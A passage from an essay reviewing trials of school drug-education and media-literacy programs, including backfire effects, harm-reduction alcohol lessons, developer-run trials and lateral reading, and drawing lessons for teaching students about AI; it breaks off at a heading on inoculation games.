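Lesson designers therefore need more than the rule "make it interactive." Ennett and colleagues found that interactive programs did better than D.A.R.E., and some programs with discussion and role-play did reduce drug use. But a district that chose curricula for their discussion, role-play and norms education would have approved Take Charge of Your Life. The program also came close to meeting the criteria that Jones and Finkelhor suggested for choosing untested internet-safety lessons, since it used methods that had worked before, drew on research about the problem and included a serious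 evaluation. Those criteria are still better than choosing by popularity, but a program can meet them and do harm.

### Whether the lessons caused the harm

A single trial can mislead, even a large one. The most obvious oddity in this one is that the analysis covered 10,028 students in program schools and only 7,292 in comparison schools, although the comparison group had one more cluster. Clusters averaged about 245 students in the program group and about 174 in the comparison group.

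Some of this gap could come from chance, since high schools differ greatly in size. Parents also had to opt in, and if schools already knew their assignment by then, more parents may have agreed at schools that were getting a new program. The comparison group might then have had a larger share of students with unusually careful parents, and those students would drink less in eleventh grade regardless of the lessons. CrimeSolutions says the groups were similar at the start in demographics and substance use, which is reassuring, but groups with similar habits at age 12 might still have differed at 17 without the program.

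Researcher bias is a poor explanation for the harmful result. *A New D.A.R.E. Curriculum Gets Mixed Reviews* (Nakashian, 2010) reports that Sloboda's team had helped design the curriculum it was testing, so the team had reason to hope for a good result. Poor teaching doesn't explain much either. Officers taught all of the lessons and covered 73% of the content on average, and leaving out a quarter of a helpful lesson should make it less helpful, not harmful.

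The police officers may have been the problem, since teenagers who dislike or fear the police might resist a message that they would accept from a teacher. The trial cannot test this, because an officer taught every program class. In *The Role of Law Enforcement Officers/Police in Drug Prevention within Educational Settings*, a review of 17 articles, 11 reported negative effects, no effect or both. But the review includes the Take Charge of Your Life trial, the ten-year follow-up and two of the reviews of D.A.R.E., so citing it as further evidence against using officers would count the same failures twice. A fair test would have officers and teachers teach the same lessons, with classes assigned to them at random.

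After the trial, D.A.R.E. came close to making such a comparison, though without random assignment, by adopting "keepin' it REAL", a curriculum that had shown promise when ordinary teachers taught it in middle schools. *Fidelity of D.A.R.E. Officers' Delivery of "keepin' it REAL"* notes that a version for fifth graders had not prevented drug use, and that critics still saw no evidence that officers could deliver the program successfully. Hansen, Beamon and colleagues (2023) tested D.A.R.E.'s delivery of the fifth-grade version in *D.A.R.E./keepin' it REAL elementary curriculum*, but the pandemic interfered. Only 24.3% of the 6,122 students who began the study had usable data a year later, so it is still unclear whether officers can deliver the program successfully.

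Sloboda and colleagues found the harm among students who had not been users in seventh grade, and mostly among white students. The program reduced marijuana use among students who already used it, by 9.8% according to the Center for Evidence-Based Crime Policy. If these subgroup results are right, a lesson given to everyone can harm the majority of students while helping the few who already have a problem. Sloboda and colleagues concluded that schools should not give the program to all students.

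Teasdale, Stephens and colleagues (2009), in *The influence of program mediators on eleventh grade outcomes*, tested whether five things the program was meant to change could explain these results: beliefs about how common drug use is, refusal skills, beliefs about consequences, attitudes, and intentions. Among marijuana users, the program had improved refusal skills and beliefs about how many others used marijuana, and these improvements accounted for the drop in use. None of the five accounted for the extra drinking and smoking among students who had not been users.

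That failure matters for anyone writing a test of an AI lesson. Teasdale and colleagues measured nearly everything the designers had thought important, but those factors did not explain the harm. An evaluator who had measured only refusal skills and beliefs about peers would have seen improvement and missed the increase in drinking.

The trial is strong evidence that Take Charge of Your Life did not prevent drinking or smoking. The evidence that it caused some drinking or smoking is reasonably good but weaker, because the groups were unequal and past-year use did not differ between them.

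### Advertising that may have made marijuana seem normal

The National Youth Anti-Drug Media Campaign delivered a similar message outside the classroom. Between 1998 and 2004, Congress gave it nearly $1 billion, mostly for advertisements telling young people to avoid marijuana. Hornik and colleagues (2008) interviewed a national sample of Americans aged 9 to 18 up to four times for *Effects of the National Youth Anti-Drug Media Campaign on Youths*. They interviewed 8,117 young people in the first round and 5,126 in the last.

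Hornik and colleagues found no effect in most of their analyses. But in one round, young people who had seen more of the campaign's advertisements later had weaker intentions to avoid marijuana and weaker anti-drug norms. In another, those who had seen more of them were more likely to start using marijuana by the next interview, although that result was only just statistically significant. The researchers concluded that the campaign was unlikely to have helped and may have had delayed harmful effects.

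Because the campaign ran nationwide, the researchers could not randomly assign some people to miss the advertisements. They compared people who remembered seeing more advertisements with people who remembered fewer, and adjusted for other differences between them. Teenagers who were already becoming interested in marijuana might have paid more attention to the advertisements, and the adjustments may not have fully corrected for that. This makes the campaign weaker evidence of harm than the school trial. However, police officers did not deliver the campaign, so it is hard to blame them for all the poor results.

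### How often researchers look for harm

Nobody knows how common harmful drug education is, because most studies don't report whether researchers checked for harm. *Evaluating the potential negative effects of school-based prevention programs* (2017) examined 93 articles on school alcohol and drug programs, of which ten reported harmful effects. Those ten included seven randomized trials, five of which found an increase in substance use. These counts don't show what share of programs do harm, or that the programs in the other 83 articles were safe.

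Biallas, Rehfuess and Stratil (2022), in *Adverse and other unintended consequences of setting-based interventions*, searched earlier reviews of programs against illegal drugs, most of them in schools. Only 18 of the 72 reviews mentioned unintended effects, and through these they found 11 original studies. Only one of the 11 had planned in advance to measure unintended effects. A program's rating can also hide harm that researchers have reported. The Inter-American Development Bank's database of programs rates Take Charge of Your Life "No Effect", directly above a description of increased drinking and smoking.

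The failures in the 11 studies varied. In a trial of Project ALERT, a well-known American program, smoking increased in the version that used teenage leaders. In another trial, marijuana use rose among students who were taught to resist peer pressure. American Indian students drank more after a program based on other cultures. In a trial outside this group of studies, the Brazilian program #Tamojunto increased first-time drinking.

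Some of these results are surely due to chance. If a program has no effect and its evaluators test 20 unrelated outcomes at the usual standard of statistical significance, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will wrongly appear to show harm (1 − 0.975²⁰). The researchers in four of the 11 studies offered chance as an explanation. They may be right, but researchers rarely treat a surprising benefit with the same suspicion. In Take Charge of Your Life, several measures of drinking moved in the same direction, which makes chance a less likely explanation, though not by as much as if the measures were independent, because a student who gets drunk counts in most of them.

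### How a lesson could backfire

Researchers have proposed several explanations for boomerang effects, usually after seeing an unexpected result, but have tested very few of them. Each explanation has a plausible counterpart in an AI lesson, and a school that knows what to look for could notice the failure early.

#### Curiosity

A lesson may make students curious about drugs they hadn't thought of trying. The extra drinking and smoking among students who had not been users fits this explanation, but curiosity was not among the five influences that Teasdale and colleagues tested. The explanation is also open to doubt because few American seventh graders would have first heard of beer in a police officer's lesson. Inhalants, which may have been new to more of them, became less appealing after the first year of lessons.

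Sexual fakes are probably more like inhalants than beer, because a student may know they exist but not how to make one. A lesson that names the apps or demonstrates how little time it takes could lead a student who had never considered making a fake to make one. A teacher can explain what such an image does to the victim and where to report it without showing how it is made. Lessons on cheating carry a similar risk if they demonstrate how a chatbot can disguise its own writing. In either case, the students to watch are those who had never done it before, because a class average could hide a change in their behavior.

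#### Implied popularity

A warning also implies that enough people are doing something for adults to worry about it. This explanation has the most evidence behind it. Hornik and colleagues reported that young people who saw the campaign's advertisements came away thinking that more of their peers used marijuana, and that those who thought so were more likely to start. Both findings were correlational. In the Take Charge of Your Life trial, beliefs about peers did not explain the harm, perhaps because the program put so much effort into correcting them.

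In an AI lesson, the failure might begin with an assembly that opens with news reports of fake images from a dozen schools. Students who had thought it bizarre to make such an image could leave thinking it is something teenagers do. Schools can check for this by asking students, before and after the lesson, how many of their classmates they think make fake images. A rise in the estimate would be an early warning, well before any measurable change in behavior.

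#### Resentment

Jones and Finkelhor described defiance in some teenagers, which psychologists call reactance. Hornik and colleagues suggested that it might explain the campaign's results, and it could also fit lessons taught by police officers, but neither study established that it was the cause.

With AI, a flat ban on using chatbots for schoolwork is the most likely trigger for a backlash, especially if the teacher uses one to write the worksheets. Students who use AI just as much as before but stop admitting it would be a more troublesome result than open defiance, which teachers could at least see. Those students would be less likely to ask a teacher whether an answer looked right, and because they hid their use, a survey of AI use would make the ban look successful.

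#### Lost credibility

A student who catches an adult exaggerating about one danger may stop believing the adult about others. A teenager who hears from a police officer that marijuana ruins lives, and then sees an older brother smoke it and go to work the next day, may also discount the officer's warnings about heroin. None of these trials tested this explanation. D.A.R.E.'s early gains in attitudes faded as students grew older, which fits this explanation, but ordinary forgetting would produce the same decline.

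This danger may be greater for AI lessons than for drug education, because AI models improve every few months while the effects of alcohol stay the same. A teacher might show the class a real error, such as an AI-generated map with misspelled countries. If students go home and get a perfect map from a newer model, they may decide that the teacher's warnings about privacy and emotional dependence are out of date too. Lessons should therefore use errors that students can still reproduce that week. A lesson can also fail if students believe the warning so completely that they reject correct answers.

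#### Influence from classmates

Discussion and group work let students influence one another, and the most persuasive student may disagree with the teacher. Researchers call it "deviancy training" when a group meant to prevent bad behavior ends up rewarding it. Biallas and colleagues found that earlier reviews most often attributed harm to changes in social norms and practices, but these were mostly after-the-fact interpretations of results rather than tests of the explanation. The explanation would fit the extra smoking in the Project ALERT classes with teenage leaders.

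It also suggests a risk in the European framework's activity with the "AI Only" and "Human Only" corners. If a popular student makes a funny, convincing case for letting the chatbot write a history essay, more students may end up in the "AI Only" corner than started there, which the teacher can check by counting them.

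## Drug education that reduced drug use

Some school programs have reduced drug use, usually by a few students in every hundred. Most of them had students practice making decisions and handling social situations over many lessons. The trials most relevant to AI literacy tested alcohol lessons that assume some teenagers will drink and teach them how to avoid getting hurt. In several well-known successes, the program's developer ran the trial, and outside researchers have not always found the same benefits.

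### Which kinds of lessons worked better

*School-based prevention for illicit drug use* (2014), a review by Cochrane, an international network that reviews health research, compares different kinds of drug lessons. It covers 51 randomized trials with 127,146 students, mostly American sixth and seventh graders. Knowledge programs present facts about drugs. Social-competence programs teach general skills such as setting goals, solving problems and coping with stress. Social-influence programs use norms education and have students practice refusing drugs. Combined programs draw on all three approaches. The table shows risk ratios, with 95% confidence intervals, for marijuana use among students in each type of program compared with students who had ordinary lessons or none.

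| Type of program | Within a year | After a year or more |
|---|---|---|
| Social competence | 0.90 (0.81 to 1.01) | 0.86 (0.74 to 1.00) |
| Social influence | 0.88 (0.72 to 1.07) | 0.95 (0.81 to 1.13) |
| Combined | 0.79 (0.59 to 1.05) | 0.83 (0.69 to 0.99) |

Only the long-term result for combined programs, from six trials with 26,910 students, is statistically significant. If 30 of every 100 students would otherwise use marijuana, a ratio of 0.83 means that 25 would use it after the lessons. Under the same starting assumption, about 28 would use drugs after D.A.R.E. But the confidence interval for combined programs runs from 21 users to almost 30, so the benefit could be substantial or close to nothing. The intervals for the three types of program also overlap too much to prove that combined programs are better than the others.

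These averages leave out trials whose reports lacked the necessary figures. Seven such trials of social-competence programs measured marijuana use within a year. Two found a significant benefit and three found no significant effect. In the other two, the comparison group did better, and the difference was significant in one.

Knowledge programs taught students more about drugs, but the only trial that also measured drug use found no effect on it. One trial is weak evidence for the common claim that facts alone don't change behavior. *School based drug prevention* (Soole, Mazerolle and Rombouts, 2005), a review of 58 studies, supports the claim further. It found that programs which mainly provided information, or mainly worked on feelings and self-esteem, were less promising and sometimes increased drug use. The two reviews probably share many trials, so they are not fully independent evidence.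 They still give AI curriculum designers reason to doubt that explaining how chatbots work will change students' behavior much unless students also practice using that knowledge.

Reviewers agree that programs in which students talk and practice with one another do better than lectures, although the advantage tends to shrink when many schools adopt a program. They agree on little else. Soole and colleagues found that teachers got better results than outside professionals, that longer programs did better, and that student leaders and booster lessons made little difference. They also found that adding family or community activities may do harm. The Scottish Government's *'What Works' in Drug Education and Prevention?* supports involving students' peers and reports modest evidence that family and community activities help. It also notes that no review recommends a single session, which counts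 against teaching AI literacy in one school assembly.

The same document reprints a United Nations checklist of features associated with good results, including interactive methods, 10 to 15 weekly sessions, trained leaders, practice in decision making, and norms education. Take Charge of Your Life, which was followed by more drinking and smoking, had most of these features. Cochrane's reviewers found that results varied widely among programs of the same type. According to the Scottish Government, they concluded that the particular program matters most, and named Life Skills Training, from the United States, and Unplugged, from Europe, as consistently positive. A school should therefore ask for a trial of the AI curriculum it is buying, because trials of similar curricula are weaker evidence than the resemblance suggests.

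### Alcohol lessons that aim to reduce harm

Harm-reduction lessons try to reduce the damage a behavior does, whether or not students give it up. *Drug education in victorian schools (DEVS)*, the plan for an Australian trial, says such a program can still encourage abstinence if there is evidence that it reduces harm. Abstinence is then one of several methods rather than the goal. AI lessons likewise aim to teach students to use AI selectively.

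#### The Australian trial

McBride, Farringdon and colleagues (2004), in *Harm minimization in school drug education*, tested the School Health and Alcohol Harm Reduction Project (SHAHRP) with more than 2,300 students at 14 government schools in Perth. Students had eight to ten lessons at age 13, when many had not yet started drinking, and a second set over five to seven weeks at age 14. They suggested drinking situations that teenagers face. In small groups, they worked out what could go wrong and how to prevent it, then practiced the skills they would need. A video of similar situations prompted more discussion. Students also learned practical facts, such as how much alcohol a standard drink contains.

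Classroom teachers led the lessons after two days of training, in which they tried each activity themselves. They taught about 81% of the material. The program cost 23.55 Australian dollars per student over two years, including training.

The researchers asked students how much they drank and how often drinking had led to any of 17 harms or risks, including fights, sexual harassment, trouble with parents or police, and problems at school. The table shows how much lower the program group's figures were than the comparison group's.

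| Months after the first survey | Alcohol consumed | Likelihood of risky drinking | Harm from own drinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 31.4% lower | 25.7% lower | 32.7% lower |
| 20 | 31.7% lower | 33.8% lower | 16.7% lower |
| 32 | Gap closing | 4.2% lower | 22.9% lower |

By the last survey, 17 months after the lessons ended, the program group was almost as likely to drink at risky levels as the comparison group, but still reported about a fifth less harm. Taken at face value, this means students had learned to get into less trouble when they drank. The equivalent goal for an AI lesson would be for students to keep using chatbots but come to less harm.

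The harm figures may be biased because they come from students who had spent weeks discussing which incidents count as harm. Those discussions could have led them to notice and report more incidents, or taught them which answers their teachers hoped for. The trial was also not perfectly randomized, because one school randomly assigned to the program chose to join the comparison group instead, though excluding it changed the results by no more than 1.5%. Some comparison schools used their own harm-reduction materials, so the trial may understate the program's benefit compared with having no such lessons.

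Schools should also read the trial itself before relying on a developer's summary of it. McBride and colleagues found no effect on the harm that students suffered from other people's drinking. The National Drug Research Institute developed the lessons, and its *What is the SHAHRP program?* instead reports a 10% reduction in that harm. It also reports a 33% reduction in harm from students' own drinking, which matches the largest of the three figures in the table.

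#### The larger British trial

In *Steps Towards Alcohol Misuse Prevention Programme (STAMPP)*, McKay, Agus and colleagues (2018) tested an adapted version in 105 schools in Northern Ireland and Scotland. They randomly chose which schools received the program, and no school dropped out. Students had six lessons of about 40 minutes at age 12 to 13 and four more the following year. The lessons covered myths about alcohol, why people do or don't drink, the effects of different amounts, and the pressures on young drinkers. In one lesson, students worked through a scenario about a night out.

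At 33 months, about a year after the last lesson, 17% of students in program schools had drunk heavily in the past 30 days, compared with 26% in the other schools. The threshold for heavy drinking was six British units of alcohol for boys and four and a half for girls, roughly two or three pints of ordinary beer. The difference is nine heavy drinkers per hundred students, with a risk ratio of about 0.66. This effect is much larger than D.A.R.E.'s and one of the strongest in drug education.

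The number of harms students reported was only 8% lower, with a confidence interval from 22% lower to 5% higher. The trial therefore doesn't show that the lessons reduced harm, but it doesn't rule out a useful reduction either, because nearly two thirds of students reported no harm, which left little to prevent.

The British and Australian trials found different effects. In Perth, harm stayed lower after the difference in risky drinking had nearly disappeared, while in Britain heavy drinking fell without a clear fall in harm. The British trial deserves more weight because it was much larger and better randomized, so the safest conclusion is that these lessons can reduce heavy drinking. It is still unclear whether they make the remaining drinking safer. A trial of AI literacy lessons could also find that use and harm don't change together, so it should measure both how much students use chatbots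 and how that use affects them.

The heavy-drinking result also calls for caution. Students reported their own drinking, and both they and some of the people collecting the data knew which schools had the program. At 24 months the difference did not meet the trial's strict standard for significance, possibly because fewer students drank heavily at that younger age, so the lessons had less to prevent. None of the other secondary outcomes differed significantly at either survey. The heavy-drinking result did hold under most assumptions about students with missing answers. It disappeared only when the researchers assumed that all of these students in program schools drank heavily and none in comparison schools did, which is very unlikely.

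McKay and colleagues also invited parents to an evening about setting family rules on alcohol. Only 9% of eligible parents in Northern Ireland and 2.5% in Scotland came, although all of them were sent a leaflet. The classroom lessons probably account for most of the effect, but this is less certain because similar lessons in a Dutch trial had an effect on drinking only when combined with a program for parents. A school planning an AI evening for parents should expect few to attend and have another way to reach the rest.

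#### Whether the lessons encourage drinking

The trials gave little sign that teaching teenagers to drink more safely encouraged drinking by suggesting that adults expect or approve of it. In Perth, students who took the lessons were more likely than others to be non-drinkers or to drink only under supervision, and McKay and colleagues received no reports of unintended harm. Parents may reasonably worry that showing students how to use a chatbot will lead them to use it more, but the alcohol lessons did not have that effect on drinking.

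Abstinence programs can also reduce harm. McBride and colleagues describe the Alcohol Misuse Prevention Programme, which taught students not to drink. Three years after it began, students who drank without supervision reported 11% less harm. But another abstinence program, Project Northlands, had no significant effect on students who were already drinking when it started, even after three years of work in and outside the classroom. This limitation matters more for AI than it did for alcohol because most American children already use AI.

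A third harm-reduction trial, in the Australian state of Victoria, found less drinking and less alcohol-related harm 15 months after a two-year program ended. *Alcohol prevention for school students*, a commentary on the trial from Drug and Alcohol Findings, calls this a strong argument for basing standard drug education on harm reduction. The trial supports the Perth results, but Richard Midford worked on both, so it is not an independent replication. Harm reduction has also had little testing with drugs other than alcohol. *Facilitators of and obstacles to practitioners’ adoption of harm reduction in cannabis* (2024) notes that most studies with young people have dealt with drinking and few with marijuana.

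### Life Skills Training and the trouble with developer-run trials

Life Skills Training is broader than the alcohol lessons. Blueprints' *LifeSkills Training (LST)*, a page from an American registry that rates prevention programs, describes 30 lessons of about 45 minutes, with 15 in the first year, 10 in the second and five in the third. Students set a personal goal and track their progress, examine how other people influence their everyday decisions, and learn ways to reduce stress. They also practice starting conversations, making requests and refusing them. Only part of the program is about drugs, and that part includes norms education. Teachers demonstrate each skill, watch students try it, give feedback, and assign practice outside class.

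The Blueprints for Healthy Youth Development registry gives LifeSkills Training its highest rating, Model Plus. Three of the 12 studies the registry examined met its standards. Gilbert Botvin, who developed the program, ran two of them with colleagues, and independent researchers ran the third.

#### What the developer's largest trial found

The developer's largest trial began in 1985 with 5,954 seventh graders at 56 schools in New York State. The first report found less smoking, drunkenness and marijuana use at the end of the three-year program. But the analysis left out students who had received less than 60% of the lessons, which removed six of the 34 program schools and none of the 22 comparison schools. Schools where teachers finish most of a curriculum may also have calmer classrooms and steadier staff, so their students might have used fewer drugs even without the program.

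Some of the analyses also used one-tailed tests, which test for an effect in only one direction. They make it easier to call a benefit statistically significant, and they cannot identify harm. When Blueprints applied a two-tailed standard to the school-level results at the end of the program, only marijuana use was still significantly lower. One-tailed tests are hard to justify in this field because a redesigned program may have increased drinking.

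Three years after the lessons ended, the researchers reached 60% of the original students and included all of those reached in the analysis, however much of the program they had received. Five of 34 comparisons were significant at the 1% level, again in one-tailed tests. If the program had no effect and the comparisons were independent, chance would produce fewer than one such result on average. The comparisons overlapped, because a student who smoked and drank counted in several of them, but the pattern still suggests a real effect on some kinds of drug use. The evidence for a later finding of less heroin and hallucinogen use is much weaker, because it comes from a mailed questionnaire that only 447 people, 7.5% of the original students, completed.

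#### What other researchers found

The independent trial that met the registry's standards covered 1,664 seventh graders at 36 rural Midwestern schools. By the end of the program, students who took Life Skills Training were less likely than the comparison group to have started using marijuana, but no less likely to have started drinking or smoking. By twelfth grade, five and a half years after the trial began, fewer of them had started smoking, but the groups did not differ in misuse of prescription drugs. These results are useful but less consistent than the program's rating might suggest.

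A trial with 732 students at nine rural Pennsylvania schools found no lasting benefit. Girls in the program used less alcohol, marijuana and inhalants at the end of seventh grade, but the differences disappeared by the end of eighth grade and did not return in ninth. Boys showed no benefit in any of the three grades. Only three schools used each version of the program, so the trial could easily have missed a modest effect.

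Poor teaching probably doesn't explain the disappointing result in Pennsylvania, because teachers delivered 90% of the lessons. In one of the developer's trials in New York City, teachers covered only 48% of the material on average, yet the odds of binge drinking were 58% lower a year after the program. The students and communities were very different, which may explain some of the difference in results. But if the amount of material taught were the main reason for success, the Pennsylvania program should have done better.

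Developers can get better results honestly, by training teachers more thoroughly or choosing schools that are keen to take part. But they also have a stake in the results and make many small choices about which students, outcomes and tests to report. An outside trial helps separate the effect of the lessons from these influences. Life Skills Training probably reduces some drug use, and the independent Midwestern trial is a better guide to how much than the most striking developer-run results. The Washington State Institute for Public Policy, a state research agency, estimated that the program produces $1,881 in benefits per student at a cost of $118, but put the chance that the benefits would exceed the costs at only 63%.

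Most AI literacy curricula are at an earlier stage, and only their developers have evaluated them. A buyer can ask whether the evaluation included every student in the schools assigned to the program, whether the developers chose the main outcome before seeing the data, and whether anyone else has repeated the evaluation.

### How the best method changes with age

A lesson that suits ten-year-olds may backfire with fourteen-year-olds. Onrust, Otten and colleagues (2015), in *School-based programmes to reduce and prevent substance use in different age groups*, compared 288 programs involving 436,180 students. In elementary school and in grades 6 and 7, programs taught to everyone reduced smoking, drinking and drug use by averages of 0.10 to 0.15 standard deviations. In grades 8 and 9, they slightly reduced smoking (*d* = 0.09) and had no reliable effect on alcohol or other drug use. The averages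 for grades 10 to 12 were as large or larger for smoking and drinking, but came from so few programs that none was statistically significant.

These averages probably overstate the programs' effects somewhat. Two thirds of the evaluations measured drug use within three months of the program, before the effects had much time to fade. Only 18% dealt adequately with missing data.

Onrust and colleagues then looked at what the better programs taught. In elementary school, these programs taught general skills such as self-control and problem solving, and information about drugs did not help. Among young children already at high risk, programs that discussed drugs did worse than those that didn't. Teaching self-control and problem solving was also linked to better results in grades 6 and 7, and norms education was linked to less smoking.

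Most surprisingly, programs that taught refusal skills were slightly worse at reducing alcohol use in grades 6 and 7 than programs that didn't, clearly worse in grades 8 and 9, and much better in grades 10 to 12. The researchers suggest that lessons on resisting friends go against what young teenagers want most, which is to fit in, while older teenagers are more comfortable standing apart.

That explanation is plausible but weakly supported. Six programs in the oldest group measured drinking, and only two of those taught refusal skills. In the paper's text, the researchers also credit self-control training and norms education with reducing drug use in this group, but their table of results shows no significant link for either. They had predicted that lessons on social pressure would work best in grades 6 and 7 and that teaching by peers would work best in grades 8 and 9, but neither did.

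The method also produces many false leads. For whole-class programs alone, the researchers tested about 190 links between an ingredient and a result, and discussed those that had less than a 10% probability of arising by chance. If no ingredient made any difference, about 19 links would pass that test. A little over 40 did, so some are probably real, but it is hard to know which. Self-control and problem solving are the best candidates because they appeared repeatedly across substances and ages.

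Older students who were already at risk benefited more from programs designed for them. In grades 10 to 12, these programs reduced smoking by 0.35 standard deviations, drinking by 0.32 and other drug use by 0.21. General information about drugs seemed to make these programs less effective against drug use, while self-control training seemed to make them more effective. For older students with a serious problem, a small program may therefore help more than another lesson for the whole class.

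### What an AI lesson could borrow

No trial has shown that these methods work for AI, so applying them relies on inference from drug education. The case is strongest where students hand their schoolwork to AI, because this, like drinking, brings an immediate reward.

Like SHAHRP and its British version, an AI lesson could use situations that students supply. A group might start with a student who has not begun an essay due the next morning. They would work out what the student would lose by submitting a chatbot's essay, then compare that with asking for an outline, getting feedback on a rough draft, or requesting an extension. Each student would practice the option they would really choose, so that they have a plan when they face the situation.

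Students would find the harm harder to see than in the alcohol lessons, because a teenager knows by the next morning that a night out went badly. An AI lesson could show the harm by having students do one assignment with the chatbot's answers and another without, then take a short quiz on both a few days later. Students who still did well on the chatbot assignment would also learn something useful, and the teacher should be ready to accept that result.

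Life Skills Training suggests that AI literacy curricula should teach self-control and include follow-up. Students could choose one kind of work they want to be able to do without AI, record for two weeks when they use AI for it, and discuss what made them give in. The class could repeat the exercise the next year with harder assignments. Elementary pupils may benefit more from practice in planning work and persisting with a difficult problem than from lessons about chatbots.

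Lessons on sexual fakes could borrow norms education and practice in handling pressure from classmates from the combined programs. A class could discuss what to do when a friend shares such an image and expects a laugh. The age findings are a reason to be careful with refusal practice at 13 or 14, so the lesson might concentrate on how to help the victim and report the image without losing friends. The goal here should still be total avoidance, not harm reduction.

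Emotional dependence on chatbots may call for the more targeted approach that helped older students at risk. A counselor could help a few lonely students learn to cope with stress and make friends, skills that Life Skills Training also teaches, without making the chatbot the main subject. The evidence is indirect, since those programs dealt with smoking, drinking and drugs.

Drug education has least to offer on accepting wrong answers, because refusing a drink does not require spotting an error first.

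## What media-literacy and online-safety lessons add

Media-literacy trials are the closest guide to whether students can learn to reject a chatbot's wrong answers. The best of them, with teenagers in India, found a clear improvement that lasted at least four months. Shorter lessons have had smaller effects, and some may only have taught people to doubt everything. Lessons about how students treat each other online have a weaker record. They have taught children new vocabulary, but there is little evidence that they changed behavior.

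### One hour of training and a four-month course

*Educative Interventions to Combat Misinformation* (Badrinathan, 2020) tested a single training session with 1,224 adults in Bihar, India, during the 2019 general election. Interviewers visited people at home for 45 to 60 minutes. They showed them how to trace a photo to its source and use a fact-checking website, explained why four political stories were false, and left a flyer with six tips. A comparison group had a similar visit about plastic pollution.

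People seemed to learn the material. At the end of the visit, fewer than 5% believed either of two stories that the interviewer had just corrected. About two weeks later, interviewers returned with 14 stories, 12 of them false. The trained group identified no more of the false stories than the comparison group. Among the false stories that favored the governing party, its supporters identified 0.14 fewer on average after the training, and other people identified 0.28 more.

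The test left little room for improvement, since people recognized an average of 9.9 of the 12 false stories. But because most of the stories were false, any lesson that made people suspicious of everything would tend to raise scores, and this lesson still showed no gain. Badrinathan did not measure whether anyone used the two checking tools between the visits.

In *Countering Misinformation Early*, Amar, Badrinathan and two colleagues (2025) then tested a much longer program with teenagers in the same state. They randomly assigned 583 villages, with 13,592 students aged 13 to 18, to a course on misinformation or a course in conversational English. Each course had four classes. The misinformation classes lasted about 90 minutes each and ran over 14 weeks, with homework in between. The first class covered what misinformation is and the damage it does. The second covered bias, both in the news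 and in people's own thinking, and the third covered checking sources and deciding what to share. In the fourth, students role-played a child whose parent repeats a false claim at dinner. The examples were mainly about health.

The table shows the effects in standard deviations. They include students who skipped classes, and only about half attended all four.

| Outcome | Soon after the course | About four months later |
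|---|---|---|
| Telling true health stories from false ones | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| Telling true political stories from false ones | Not measured | 0.31 |
| Judging which sources to trust | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| Deciding which stories to share | 0.21 | Not measured |
| Parents telling true health stories from false ones | Not measured | 0.27 |

These are large effects for a school program. Six of the eight stories in the first test had not come up in class, and the course had avoided politics altogether, so students must have learned something they could apply to new claims. Yet they did no better than the comparison group on questions about concepts from the second class, such as confirmation bias, so a school that tested only vocabulary would have concluded that the course failed. Drug education often produces the opposite result, increasing students' knowledge without changing what they do.

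The effect on parents is a pleasant surprise, because the British alcohol program drew no more than 9% of parents to an evening meeting. Amar and colleagues suggest that the homework and printed summaries may have started conversations at home. An AI course could easily do the same by having students check a chatbot's answer to a question a parent cares about.

The researchers measured students' behavior only through surveys. They offered students a chance to win a subscription to either a newspaper or an entertainment magazine, and asked whether they would volunteer to correct rumors in their community. The course had no overall effect on these choices, though it did affect the choices boys made. So the evidence is strong that students could judge claims better when an interviewer asked them to, but much weaker that they did so on their own.

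The two trials are not enough to conclude that six hours of teaching works and one hour doesn't, because they also differed in their students' ages, in the subject, and in whether people learned in a class or alone with a stranger during a tense election. Within the longer trial, students needed at least two classes to show any benefit and three for most outcomes, although those who kept coming may have been keener to begin with. The misinformation course also had specially recruited teachers, including journalists and fact checkers, while a different group taught English, so some of the effect may come from better teachers.

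This affects the cost of the course, which Amar and colleagues estimate at $4.84 per student, or less than $1 if ordinary school teachers give it. They did not test the cheaper version. Schoenberger, a journalist who wrote about the trial, reports that the next study will compare two ways of teaching media literacy in Brazilian public schools. That comparison should help show which parts of such a course matter.

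### Lateral reading

Lateral reading means leaving an unfamiliar web page to find out what other sources say about it. Wineburg and McGrew (2017), in *Lateral Reading*, presented it as a way of reading less and learning more. It is how professional fact checkers work. According to Andrews (2022), in *It doesn’t take long to learn how to spot misinformation online*, the Stanford group behind the method had found that dubious websites fooled historians and college students far more easily than fact checkers. A student who reads laterally does the following:

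1. Stop before reading the page closely.
2. Open a new tab and search for the organization or author.
3. Scan the list of results before clicking, because the top result is not always the most reliable.
4. Find out what view the source takes, what it knows about the topic and what it might gain.
5. Decide how far to trust it on this topic, and go back to the page only if it is worth the time.

*Lateral Reading on the Open Internet*, by Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues, describes a sample lesson that uses two sources with misleading appearances. The teacher first displays the website of the Against Malaria Foundation and judges it only by what is on the page. Its ".com" address, plain design, simple bullet points and prominent requests for money might make students suspicious. Groups of students then search for the charity elsewhere and learn that an independent charity evaluator rates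 it as highly cost-effective. The second source is a social media post by a doctor with over 280,000 followers. A search reveals that he sells disputed supplements and that the US Food and Drug Administration has warned him several times about illegal claims.

This pairing is a good model for an AI lesson. A class that saw only the doctor's post might learn to distrust social media, or doctors. From the malaria charity example, students learn that checking can also give them a reason to trust something.

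#### What the school trial found

In spring 2019, Wineburg and colleagues at Stanford tested six lessons with about 500 students in government classes at six high schools in one Midwestern city. Half the students had their usual lessons. The other half took the new lessons over three months, from teachers who had been trained to teach them. These students' average score on a test of judging online sources doubled, but only to about half of the possible points.

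It is not entirely clear how classes were assigned to each group. Andrews calls the study a randomized experiment, and the researchers' own summary of *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet* mentions a cluster-randomized analysis, but an earlier abstract describes a matched comparison. If the classes were matched rather than randomly assigned, the new lessons may have gone to keener teachers, who might account for part of the gain.

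The test also closely resembled the lessons. In one task, students judged a climate website funded by fossil fuel companies, and in another, a dramatic photo posted by an unknown person. Students could improve on these tasks just by becoming more suspicious. Other tasks reduced this problem by asking students to choose the better of two sources, such as a well-referenced Wikipedia article and a personal page with a university address. But in every task, students were told that they had something to evaluate, a prompt they don't get when doing ordinary homework.

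An earlier pilot with 441 students had no comparison group, but after seeing the students' answers and talking to their teachers, the researchers decided to teach fewer strategies and spend more time on lateral reading. *Lateral reading* (2021) reports that college students in an online course also improved from pretest to posttest. Designers of an AI curriculum that tries to cover 19 competences could learn from the pilot researchers' decision to teach fewer strategies.

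### Tips and inoculation games

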